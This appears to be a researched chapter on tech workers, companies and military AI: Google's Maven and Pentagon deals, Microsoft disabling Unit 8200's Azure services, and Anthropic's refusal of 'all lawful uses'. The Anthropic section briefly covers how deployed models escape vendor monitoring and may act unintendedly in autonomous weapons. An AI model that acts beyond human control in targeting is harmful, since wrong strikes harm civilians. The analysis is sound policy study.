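On 1 June 2018 Greene told her division that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She also said Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively.

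### The AI Principles of 2018

Six days later Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technology made mainly to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. It also ruled out technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

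The pledge in Google's AI principles fell well short of what the staff had asked for. Software that finds trucks in drone footage is arguably not a technology whose principal purpose is to injure people, even if it helps someone else to do so. Google seems to have thought that the principles allowed Maven, at least for a while. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) refused to cancel the contract early and said that Google would complete it in a way "consistent with our AI principles". The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the pledge might not have prevented a similar contract.

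The pledge may still have had some effect. Later in 2018, Google dropped its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth $10 billion. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, attributes the withdrawal to the principles. Alex Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind who campaigned against the 2026 agreement and then resigned, so he writes as both an insider and a committed opponent.

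### Who took over Maven

Project Maven is a good test of the argument that refusing military work only changes who does it, because eight years have passed and much of the history is now public.

Kraus reports that Google's algorithms supported Pentagon operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company doing the maintenance, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Wingfield and Gold also reported Apple's decision in *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition*. At least one large technology company besides Google therefore declined to take part.

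Other companies were willing to work on Project Maven. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* describes subcontracts under Pentagon deals with ECS Federal, worth $30 million for Microsoft, starting in 2019, and $20 million for Amazon, starting in 2020. These subcontracts do not mention Maven, but Jack Poulson, the former Google researcher who found them, linked them to the project because other subcontracts under the same deals mention it. According to Kraus, Microsoft had worked with the project from its early days, so it did not simply replace Google.

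For the map display, Cukor flew to Palantir, a data analysis company he had worked with in Afghanistan. Palantir spent six months developing a pilot in competition with other firms, and that pilot became the Maven Smart System. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts the common claim that Palantir "took over" from Google, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft did next. Still, Palantir has become the main company involved. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In 2026 the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

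The military got the technology it wanted from Palantir, a keener supplier than Google, so anyone who signed the 2018 letter hoping to keep AI out of targeting did not succeed. Palantir's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, and someone who worked on Maven told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

If Google's refusal delayed Maven, it did more than change the supplier. One member of the Maven team thinks it did cause a delay. He blames Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a mistaken American drone strike during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. He thinks Maven would have had AI on the drone's video feed by then if Google had stayed.

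He would need to show that the software would have been ready, that it would have recognised the civilians and that the officers would have heeded it. Faster targeting can also lead commanders to order more strikes, as Kraus points out, so the delay might have saved lives elsewhere. Nobody can calculate the net effect with any confidence. But critics can't consistently claim both that Google's staff changed nothing and that they caused deaths through delay. An engineer who objected to taking part achieved that aim by refusing, regardless of what Palantir did next.

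### Removal of the pledge in 2025

On 4 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump returned to office, Google announced new AI principles that no longer included the list of applications the company would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. According to Turner, he defended the change by saying that Google needed to work with governments for democratic values to win out.

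Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. The 2018 principles already applied such a test to technologies that might cause harm in general, but they excluded weapons and certain kinds of surveillance however large the benefits. In terms of the decision rules described earlier, Google replaced a fixed limit with its own weighing of expected harms and benefits. Turner objects that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot argue its way out of the commitment later. He was especially annoyed that Hassabis told staff the principles "haven't changed".

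Hassabis's position has some merit, because a ban on all weapons would keep a company out of missile defence, which few people find objectionable. But Turner's proposal, a 25-page set of contract terms that he sent to Hassabis in April 2026, would have allowed missile defence while ruling out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people. A company can work with democratic governments and still limit what they may do with its product, so Hassabis's argument does not explain why Google needed to drop every limit.

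Turner notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, criticised the company in 2025 for reversing its position on military uses.

### The classified agreement of 2026

By February 2026 Google had reportedly accepted "all lawful purposes" as the standard for the Pentagon's unclassified use of Gemini. On 27 April Google amended an existing contract to allow Gemini's use on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. Google confirmed the agreement the next day, The Next Web reports. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

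The contract does mention limits. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes it as stating that Google's technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate" human oversight. A Google spokesperson said publicly that the company remained committed to the consensus against such uses, according to *Google's Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations*.

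Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. "Should not" is advice, and Google has no right to veto a lawful use. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. This is a larger concession than a weak usage policy, because Google gives up technical limits as well as contractual ones.

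Even if the limits were binding, much would depend on what counts as "appropriate" oversight. Manson's book quotes an officer who described approving Maven's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A human was involved, but it is doubtful that he exercised much judgement.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock agreed that they looked more permissive, but noted that OpenAI had released only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

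Google would also struggle to find out whether the Pentagon was following the advice. Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's isolated network, so no questions or answers reach the company. He has no direct knowledge of the arrangement, but it would be strange for a commander to send secret plans to a commercial data centre.

Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The reviewers could judge that project because its purpose was obvious. But a general-purpose model on a classified network might be used both to summarise supply reports and to help choose targets, and no reviewer at Google would see either use.

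One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. He was more worried about the precedent, because he expected the terms to be hard to tighten once the models are more capable.

### What staff did in 2026

Turner began organising in February, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its red lines. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed a petition asking Dean to oppose an agreement. Dean and some other Google employees signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner says senior managers repeatedly assured him that Google would never accept "all lawful use".

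In late April, more than 600 Google staff, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that the signatories came from both DeepMind and the cloud division. Google signed the agreement anyway, within about a day of the letter becoming public.

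The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, a quarter of the 2018 total. This number probably understates the opposition, because Google never announced the agreement internally and many employees had not heard of it. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the organisers promised to continue and declared that "Maven is not over".

A few people left. Besides Turner, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, resigned over the Pentagon contracts. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported his departure in June. In October the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori, who had joined to work on routing power through electrical grids, resigned. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. That month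 the BBC spoke to several other workers who had left or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Dean also left, in August, but his departure should not be counted as a protest. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as part of a wider upheaval at DeepMind, in which Hassabis also stepped down as chief executive. Turner, who would have liked Dean to resign over the Pentagon, acknowledges that no public information shows he did.

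### Why the protest worked in 2018

The simplest explanation is that Google needed its engineers more in 2018. The staff letter made this argument, and Greene's remark about the backlash suggests that managers took it seriously. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and the prospect of AI replacing programmers have since weakened the staff's position. She also said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

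But a handful of AI researchers are now more valuable to their employers than almost any engineer was in 2018. Turner's plan relied on this. He thought Google would accept losing 100 ordinary engineers but not losing Dean. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the contract would surely contain at least one binding limit. That inference is shaky, since Pichai might not have believed such a threat. If no star researcher made the threat, though, the events of 2026 show only that a petition no longer conveys a credible threat to leave, and competition for talent may still matter.

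The size of the market explains less than one might expect, because Google was willing to risk substantial military revenue in 2018. If Maven had been worth only $9 million, Google could have dropped it without much thought, but its own staff expected $250 million a year, and the JEDI contract was far larger. The sums have grown since then. Kraus reports that the latest Pentagon budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. A company will find it harder to stay out of a market of that size, especially when its competitors are already in it.

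Trump was president in both 2018 and 2026, so the party in power cannot by itself explain the difference. The penalty for refusing had changed by 2026. When Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and Google signed two months later. Turner thinks Google was particularly exposed because of its many government contracts and its antitrust cases. This could well explain why Google accepted such weak terms, but not why it removed the weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

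The military also depends on frontier models much more than it did on Maven's flickering labels. In principle this should give a supplier more bargaining power, as it did for Anthropic while Claude was the only such model on classified networks. But by the time Google signed, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms, and the Pentagon could have managed without Gemini. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did, but he thinks an early refusal by Google might have encouraged OpenAI to hold out alongside Anthropic, though this can't be checked now.

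The kind of product probably mattered as well. In 2018 the staff objected to a single project, which Google could end without changing anything else it sold. Schools, hospitals and the Pentagon all use the same Gemini model, so an engineer who improves its reasoning improves it for all of them, and an objector at DeepMind can't transfer away from the military work.

Two disputes are too few to show how much each of these causes contributed. The penalty for refusing and the presence of willing rivals probably mattered most in 2026, because together they meant that a refusal would have harmed Google a great deal and the Pentagon fairly little.

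The 2018 protest made the Pentagon warier of Google. In March 2026 the New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven, and feared that it might back out again. The court brief added to their doubts. Google's reputation for listening to its staff was now hurting its business, and agreeing to advisory limits and adjustable safeguards was one way to shed that reputation.

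## Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence, 2025

When Google's staff protested against Project Maven, Google let the contract run out. Microsoft went further in September 2025, switching off services that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, was using in the middle of a war. The unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which rents out storage and computing power in the company's data centres.

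### What Unit 8200 stored

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200 moved recordings of Palestinians' phone calls to Azure. The unit's own servers could hold only the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, whether it suspected them or not.

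Yossi Sariel, who then commanded the unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft engineers and the unit later built a separate area of Azure together. Microsoft told the reporters that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that the work concerned cybersecurity, and that the company had not known about any stored calls.

The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of other army units also bought cloud services from Microsoft. Sources said the project aimed to store "a million calls an hour". If the average call lasted three minutes, that rate would fill 11,500 terabytes in less than six months, so the unit either fell well short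 of its goal or deleted older recordings.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Several sources insisted that the project had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. An archive of everyone's calls could easily serve all three purposes, but since the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how often it served each.

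### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft had looked into its Israeli business three months earlier. The Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Fortune, citing the AP's findings, said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then cross-check with its own AI targeting systems.

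Microsoft (2025) responded in May with the results of an internal review and additional fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

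These blind spots do not explain why the review missed the phone calls, which were apparently stored on Azure, in Microsoft's own data centres. Microsoft does not read its customers' files, and the employees who knew most may not have spoken up. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives of the Israeli subsidiary had heard the unit was running out of space for audio files. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Microsoft did not release the review, so outsiders could not judge how thoroughly the reviewers had searched.

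### Protests and dismissals

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, had been campaigning against the Israeli contracts since 2024. It wanted Microsoft to cut all ties with Israel and pay reparations to Palestinians.

Microsoft repeatedly fired people who protested at work. *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024) reports the first two dismissals, in October 2024. *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that two more workers lost their jobs after interrupting the company's anniversary celebrations in April 2025. In May, the engineer Joe Lopez shouted at Nadella during a conference speech and then emailed colleagues to dispute the company's account of how Israel used Azure. *Microsoft fires worker who protested company's deal with Israeli military*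 (Fortune, 2025) reports his dismissal and the group's allegation that Microsoft blocked internal emails containing words such as "Gaza".

The protests escalated after the Guardian's report. In late August police arrested seven people who had occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired two of them and two employees who had joined protest camps at its headquarters, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. That brought the dismissals to at least nine. The company cited serious breaches of its policies and said the demonstrations had "created significant safety concerns".

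In July, 60 shareholders also pressed Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse AI. Together they held $80 million of shares, a negligible stake in a company worth more than $3 trillion, so their request mattered mainly as publicity.

### How Microsoft found evidence without reading the data

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, with technical help from a consulting firm. It addressed a much narrower question than the May review because the Guardian had named a customer, a kind of data and a place.

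The relevant rule, which Microsoft said was part of its standard terms of service, banned using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had applied this principle "in every country around the world" for more than two decades. The rule therefore protected Palestinians from surveillance by an Israeli customer, whereas Anthropic's red line on surveillance covers only Americans.

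Microsoft also promises its customers privacy, and Smith said nobody at the company had opened the ministry's files during the investigation. Covington examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. To bill its customers, a cloud company has to record how much storage each one uses, in which region, and which services it runs, but these records don't show what the customer's files contain.

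Such records rarely prove misuse by themselves. Thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands could be drone video or backups of office files. But the records can support or undermine a specific allegation from someone who knows what the data is. Smith said the investigators had found evidence for "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He thanked the newspaper because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access under its privacy commitments.

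This method leaves some doubt about what Unit 8200 did. The Decoder points out that the investigators never examined the contents of the data. According to Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, the Guardian reported that Microsoft privately told Israeli officials that the unit had violated the company's terms. Smith's public statement is more cautious, referring to ensuring compliance with the terms but not explicitly declaring a breach. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company's final account, adds that it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate. Microsoft does not report the ministry's answer, but it kept the services off.

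### What stopped and what continued

On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reports that the unit lost large-scale data processing and AI analysis tools. Microsoft has never published a list of the disabled services.

Microsoft continued most of its work with the ministry, supplying software, other Azure services and AI services such as translation, and it kept helping to protect Israel from cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted a spokesperson for No Azure for Apartheid, who complained that Microsoft had disabled "only a small subset of services" for one unit. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military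 or other government bodies, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

The unit seems to have kept its recordings. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's finding that up to 8,000 terabytes of data left the Dutch data centre soon after the August report. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft's largest cloud competitor. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

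Israeli officials played down the damage. The defence ministry said it had "acted through all required methods to ensure there would be no harm", according to All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access*. Military officials told Israeli reporters that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing, but Israel Hayom warned that the unit might temporarily be less efficient at the analysis it used to prepare strikes in Gaza.

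On the surveillance, the military said in August that it followed international law and worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. It later said that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands.

### Since the withdrawal

Microsoft kept investigating, and in spring 2026 it sent a team to Israel to examine how its sales staff had dealt with the defence ministry, according to *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Head office suspected the local managers of not being open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, Globes reports. Alon Haimovich, who ran the Israeli subsidiary, left in May along with several managers responsible for governance, and Microsoft France took temporary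 charge. Microsoft announced only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised his record, The National (2026) reported.

Covington's factual findings did not change after September. In June 2026 Microsoft closed the inquiry and listed five reforms, including stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns about how customers use its technology. It also promised to review how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Microsoft doesn't explain why this review was necessary. One plausible reason is that an employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a military customer is doing and be legally barred from telling head office, in which case a better reporting channel would not help much.

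Some staff were still dissatisfied. ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reports that a technician in Italy resigned over Microsoft's support for Unit 8200 and called on colleagues to use their power as the people who build the company's technology.

The defence ministry has become less dependent on Microsoft. Globes cites estimates that defence units have moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

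The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that Microsoft's restrictions were also complicating the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the attack of 7 October. He has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings prosecutors want to use. If the report is right, backing up a recording may not preserve everything a court needs to trust it.

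### Why Microsoft acted

Staff had protested for more than a year. Microsoft had fired some of them, and a review had found nothing. The company disabled the services seven weeks after the Guardian's report, and Smith thanked the newspaper but not the protesters. The timing suggests that the newspaper's evidence influenced the decision more than the protests did.

But the staff probably deserve more credit than this comparison suggests. The Guardian's evidence included leaked company documents, and some of its sources worked for Microsoft, so objectors inside the company may have supplied some of the evidence the protesters lacked. Smith also announced the decision in a message to employees, telling them "I know many of you care about this topic". Without the protests, Microsoft might have found it easier to deny the report and wait.

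European law is another possible explanation, since Microsoft risked lawsuits and questions from privacy regulators because the data was in the Netherlands. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that European laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, but the unit went ahead anyway.

Microsoft also risked fairly little by this decision. It had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, but its annual revenue is more than $280 billion. Israel's defence ministry also still wanted Windows and Office, which limited how far it could retaliate. In 2026, Google's staff were asking the company to defy its own government, which could harm Google far more than Israel could harm Microsoft.

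### The supplier as a weak point

Military planners can read the same events as a warning. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* argues that command systems, battlefield maps and border control now rely on commercial clouds, so a compliance officer abroad could disable far more than an archive of phone calls. Pentagon officials came to fear that Anthropic could do something similar to them.

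Unit 8200's case was milder than the institute's scenario. The unit had weeks of public warning, time to copy its data and, reportedly, another supplier, none of which an army would have if it lost its targeting software overnight. But planners who prepare for the worst case will consider what a supplier could do, and Microsoft had shown that a supplier would cut off services during a war without a court order or a government request.

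In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025), Yotam Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime, so a technology company may be the only outside check on abusive surveillance. But he also warns that if companies often cut off agencies that depend on them, the agencies will avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. He also asks where Microsoft's principle stops, since an intelligence unit can use Excel and Windows for surveillance too.

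Israel's main cloud suppliers, Google and Amazon, reportedly may not suspend its access even if it breaks their terms of service, according to The Jerusalem Post. The restriction is part of Nimbus, their 2021 contract with the Israeli government. The Wire, which republished +972 Magazine's report on the leaked documents, adds that Israeli officials had anticipated pressure from the companies' employees and shareholders. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF asked Amazon and Google why they could not do what Microsoft had done. If the leaked terms are genuine, their contract does not allow it.

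If Unit 8200's recordings did go to Amazon under those terms, Microsoft's withdrawal moved them from a company that could refuse service to one that had promised not to. Amazon employees who object would have to persuade the company to break a contract rather than enforce one.

A contract could instead let a supplier withdraw after a long notice period, so that the customer could move its data and find a replacement. That would ease most of the planners' fear of a sudden shutdown. But the longer the notice, the more easily a surveillance programme can continue elsewhere without interruption. Staff who only want to stop contributing might accept that, but those who want the surveillance to end would gain very little.

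## The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses and Anthropic's two refusals

Microsoft had grounds to cut off Unit 8200 because its standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. That same autumn, the Pentagon was asking its AI suppliers to replace such terms with "all lawful uses". Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

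Anthropic's lawsuit made many of the private emails public. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputes and is the best guide to what happened.

### Claude's classified work before the dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude.

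Military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. It allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, attack computer systems and collect some kinds of intelligence, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was therefore defending terms that the Pentagon had worked under for two years.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those terms. Once it delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't see the users' questions, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring software can't block anything. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, reported that Anthropic had also built the two limits into its models, whereas the court calls the military policy "a purely contractual limit".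 Both may be partly right. Claude's training still affects how it answers, so it might decline some requests, but nobody at Anthropic could access a military network to stop an operation.

### The talks and the January memorandum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Emil Michael had taken charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August and found the existing terms too restrictive, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

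From December to early March, Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract wording, and the court found their private negotiations consistently respectful. In January Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

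On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended the demand to every supplier. In his AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Michael had been negotiating over Anthropic's terms, but after the memorandum he could hardly give the company an exception without going against Hegseth's order.

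A uniform rule has a practical advantage. A commander who uses models from four companies can't easily keep track of four sets of prohibitions during an operation, particularly if contractors have built the models into other software.

But "lawful" is a less definite standard than it sounds. The Pentagon's own lawyers decide first what the law allows, often in secret, and many of the military's safeguards are departmental policies that a secretary can change. In the same memorandum, Hegseth told Michael's office to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

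An incident in January added to the mistrust. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played in the raid. According to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed concern. The court, describing what appears to be the same incident, found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

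### The missile scenario

Michael tested Anthropic's position with hypothetical emergencies. In the best known, a missile is heading for the United States, and the military wants Claude's help to shoot it down. He asked whether the ban on autonomous weapons would interfere.

Accounts of Amodei's answer conflict. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Michael asked the question about hypersonic missiles in early December, and that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official says the question was about an intercontinental ballistic missile and came up at a meeting in January, and that Amodei answered, roughly, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Michael later swore in a court declaration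 that the meeting took place on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" to get an exception to a red line.

Anthropic called the story "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every contract version Anthropic proposed would have let its models support missile defence. Michael's account on a podcast in March partly supports this. He said he had described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond, and that Anthropic had replied, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that."

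Both sides may be describing parts of the same conversation. Anthropic could have offered a written exception for missile defence and also suggested a phone call for cases nobody had thought of. Or it could have suggested the phone call first and offered the exception later. The public evidence doesn't show which of these, if either, happened.

Michael judged a permanent rule by the most extreme case it might have to cover. This is a reasonable way to look for flaws, and if the contract required a phone call, he found a serious one. Ninety seconds is barely enough time to reach the right person, so the term would be unacceptable no matter how unlikely the attack.

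The scenario shows little beyond that. Anthropic could give permission in advance, and both sides say it offered to. Claude would also have kept working if Anthropic hadn't answered the phone, because Anthropic has no control over a model on a military network. An officer could have used Claude first and left any contract dispute to the lawyers afterwards.

The model might still refuse, or be too slow or inaccurate. Specialised tracking software normally steers interceptors, and a large language model would be an odd choice for the task. Testing would reveal such problems, but a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would not fix them. The scenario also has no bearing on Anthropic's other red line, because compiling profiles of the American population does not have to be done in 90 seconds.

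### What a contract could have included

Michael's better argument was about the cases he could not foresee. He said that after the missile scenario he raised a drone swarm, Anthropic offered another exception, and he gave up on that approach because he couldn't predict every use of AI "for the next 20 years". A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Any list of exceptions would leave something out, and an officer unsure whether one applied might hesitate at the worst moment.

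However, the July 2025 agreement ran for only two years, so the parties could have revised the list at each renewal. They could also have added an emergency clause. It might have let a commander use Claude for any lawful purpose to stop an imminent attack, provided that the Pentagon told Anthropic within three days. Anthropic would have promised not to withdraw its service in the meantime. The table compares this hypothetical clause with the other options.

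| Contract term | Incoming missile | Emergency nobody foresaw | Lawful use that Anthropic thinks unsafe or abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, with exceptions by phone | Permission may come too late | Permission may come too late | Prohibited |
| Ban, with a written exception for missile defence | Allowed | Permission may come too late | Prohibited |
| The same, plus an emergency clause | Allowed | Allowed, with notice afterwards | Prohibited, unless officials stretch the clause |
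| All lawful uses | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A planner who worries only about the two kinds of emergency has no reason to prefer "all lawful uses" to an emergency clause. The two rules differ in the last column, which has its own worst cases, such as a weapon that attacks the wrong people or a government that keeps files on its critics. A planner who used the missile to justify "all lawful uses" would be ignoring those cases.

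The emergency clause has weaknesses. Officials would decide what counted as an emergency, and Anthropic would have to trust them to report it. The clause also would not have given Michael what he seems to have wanted most, a supplier that would work with him on swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles. Those take years to develop in ordinary conditions, so the clause would not have covered that work. Amodei says that Anthropic offered joint research on making such systems reliable and that the Pentagon did not accept. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who would decide when the weapons were ready.

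### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons partly because of concerns about reliability. Language models sometimes act in ways their makers did not intend, and the court notes that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. Amodei also says fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops. He supports partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

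Speed and judgement are hard to combine, as a rough calculation shows. If software proposed 1,000 targets in a day, roughly the pace of the first American strikes on Iran, and 1% of them were wrong, the military would attack ten wrong targets unless somebody noticed. One officer working without sleep would have about 86 seconds to check each target. More officers could give each target more attention, but a commander under pressure may prefer to trust the software.

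People also make terrible mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement by drawing on a 27-hour firefight his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. His title is a reminder that keeping a human in charge does not guarantee a good decision, and that a fair test would compare AI with tired and frightened soldiers.

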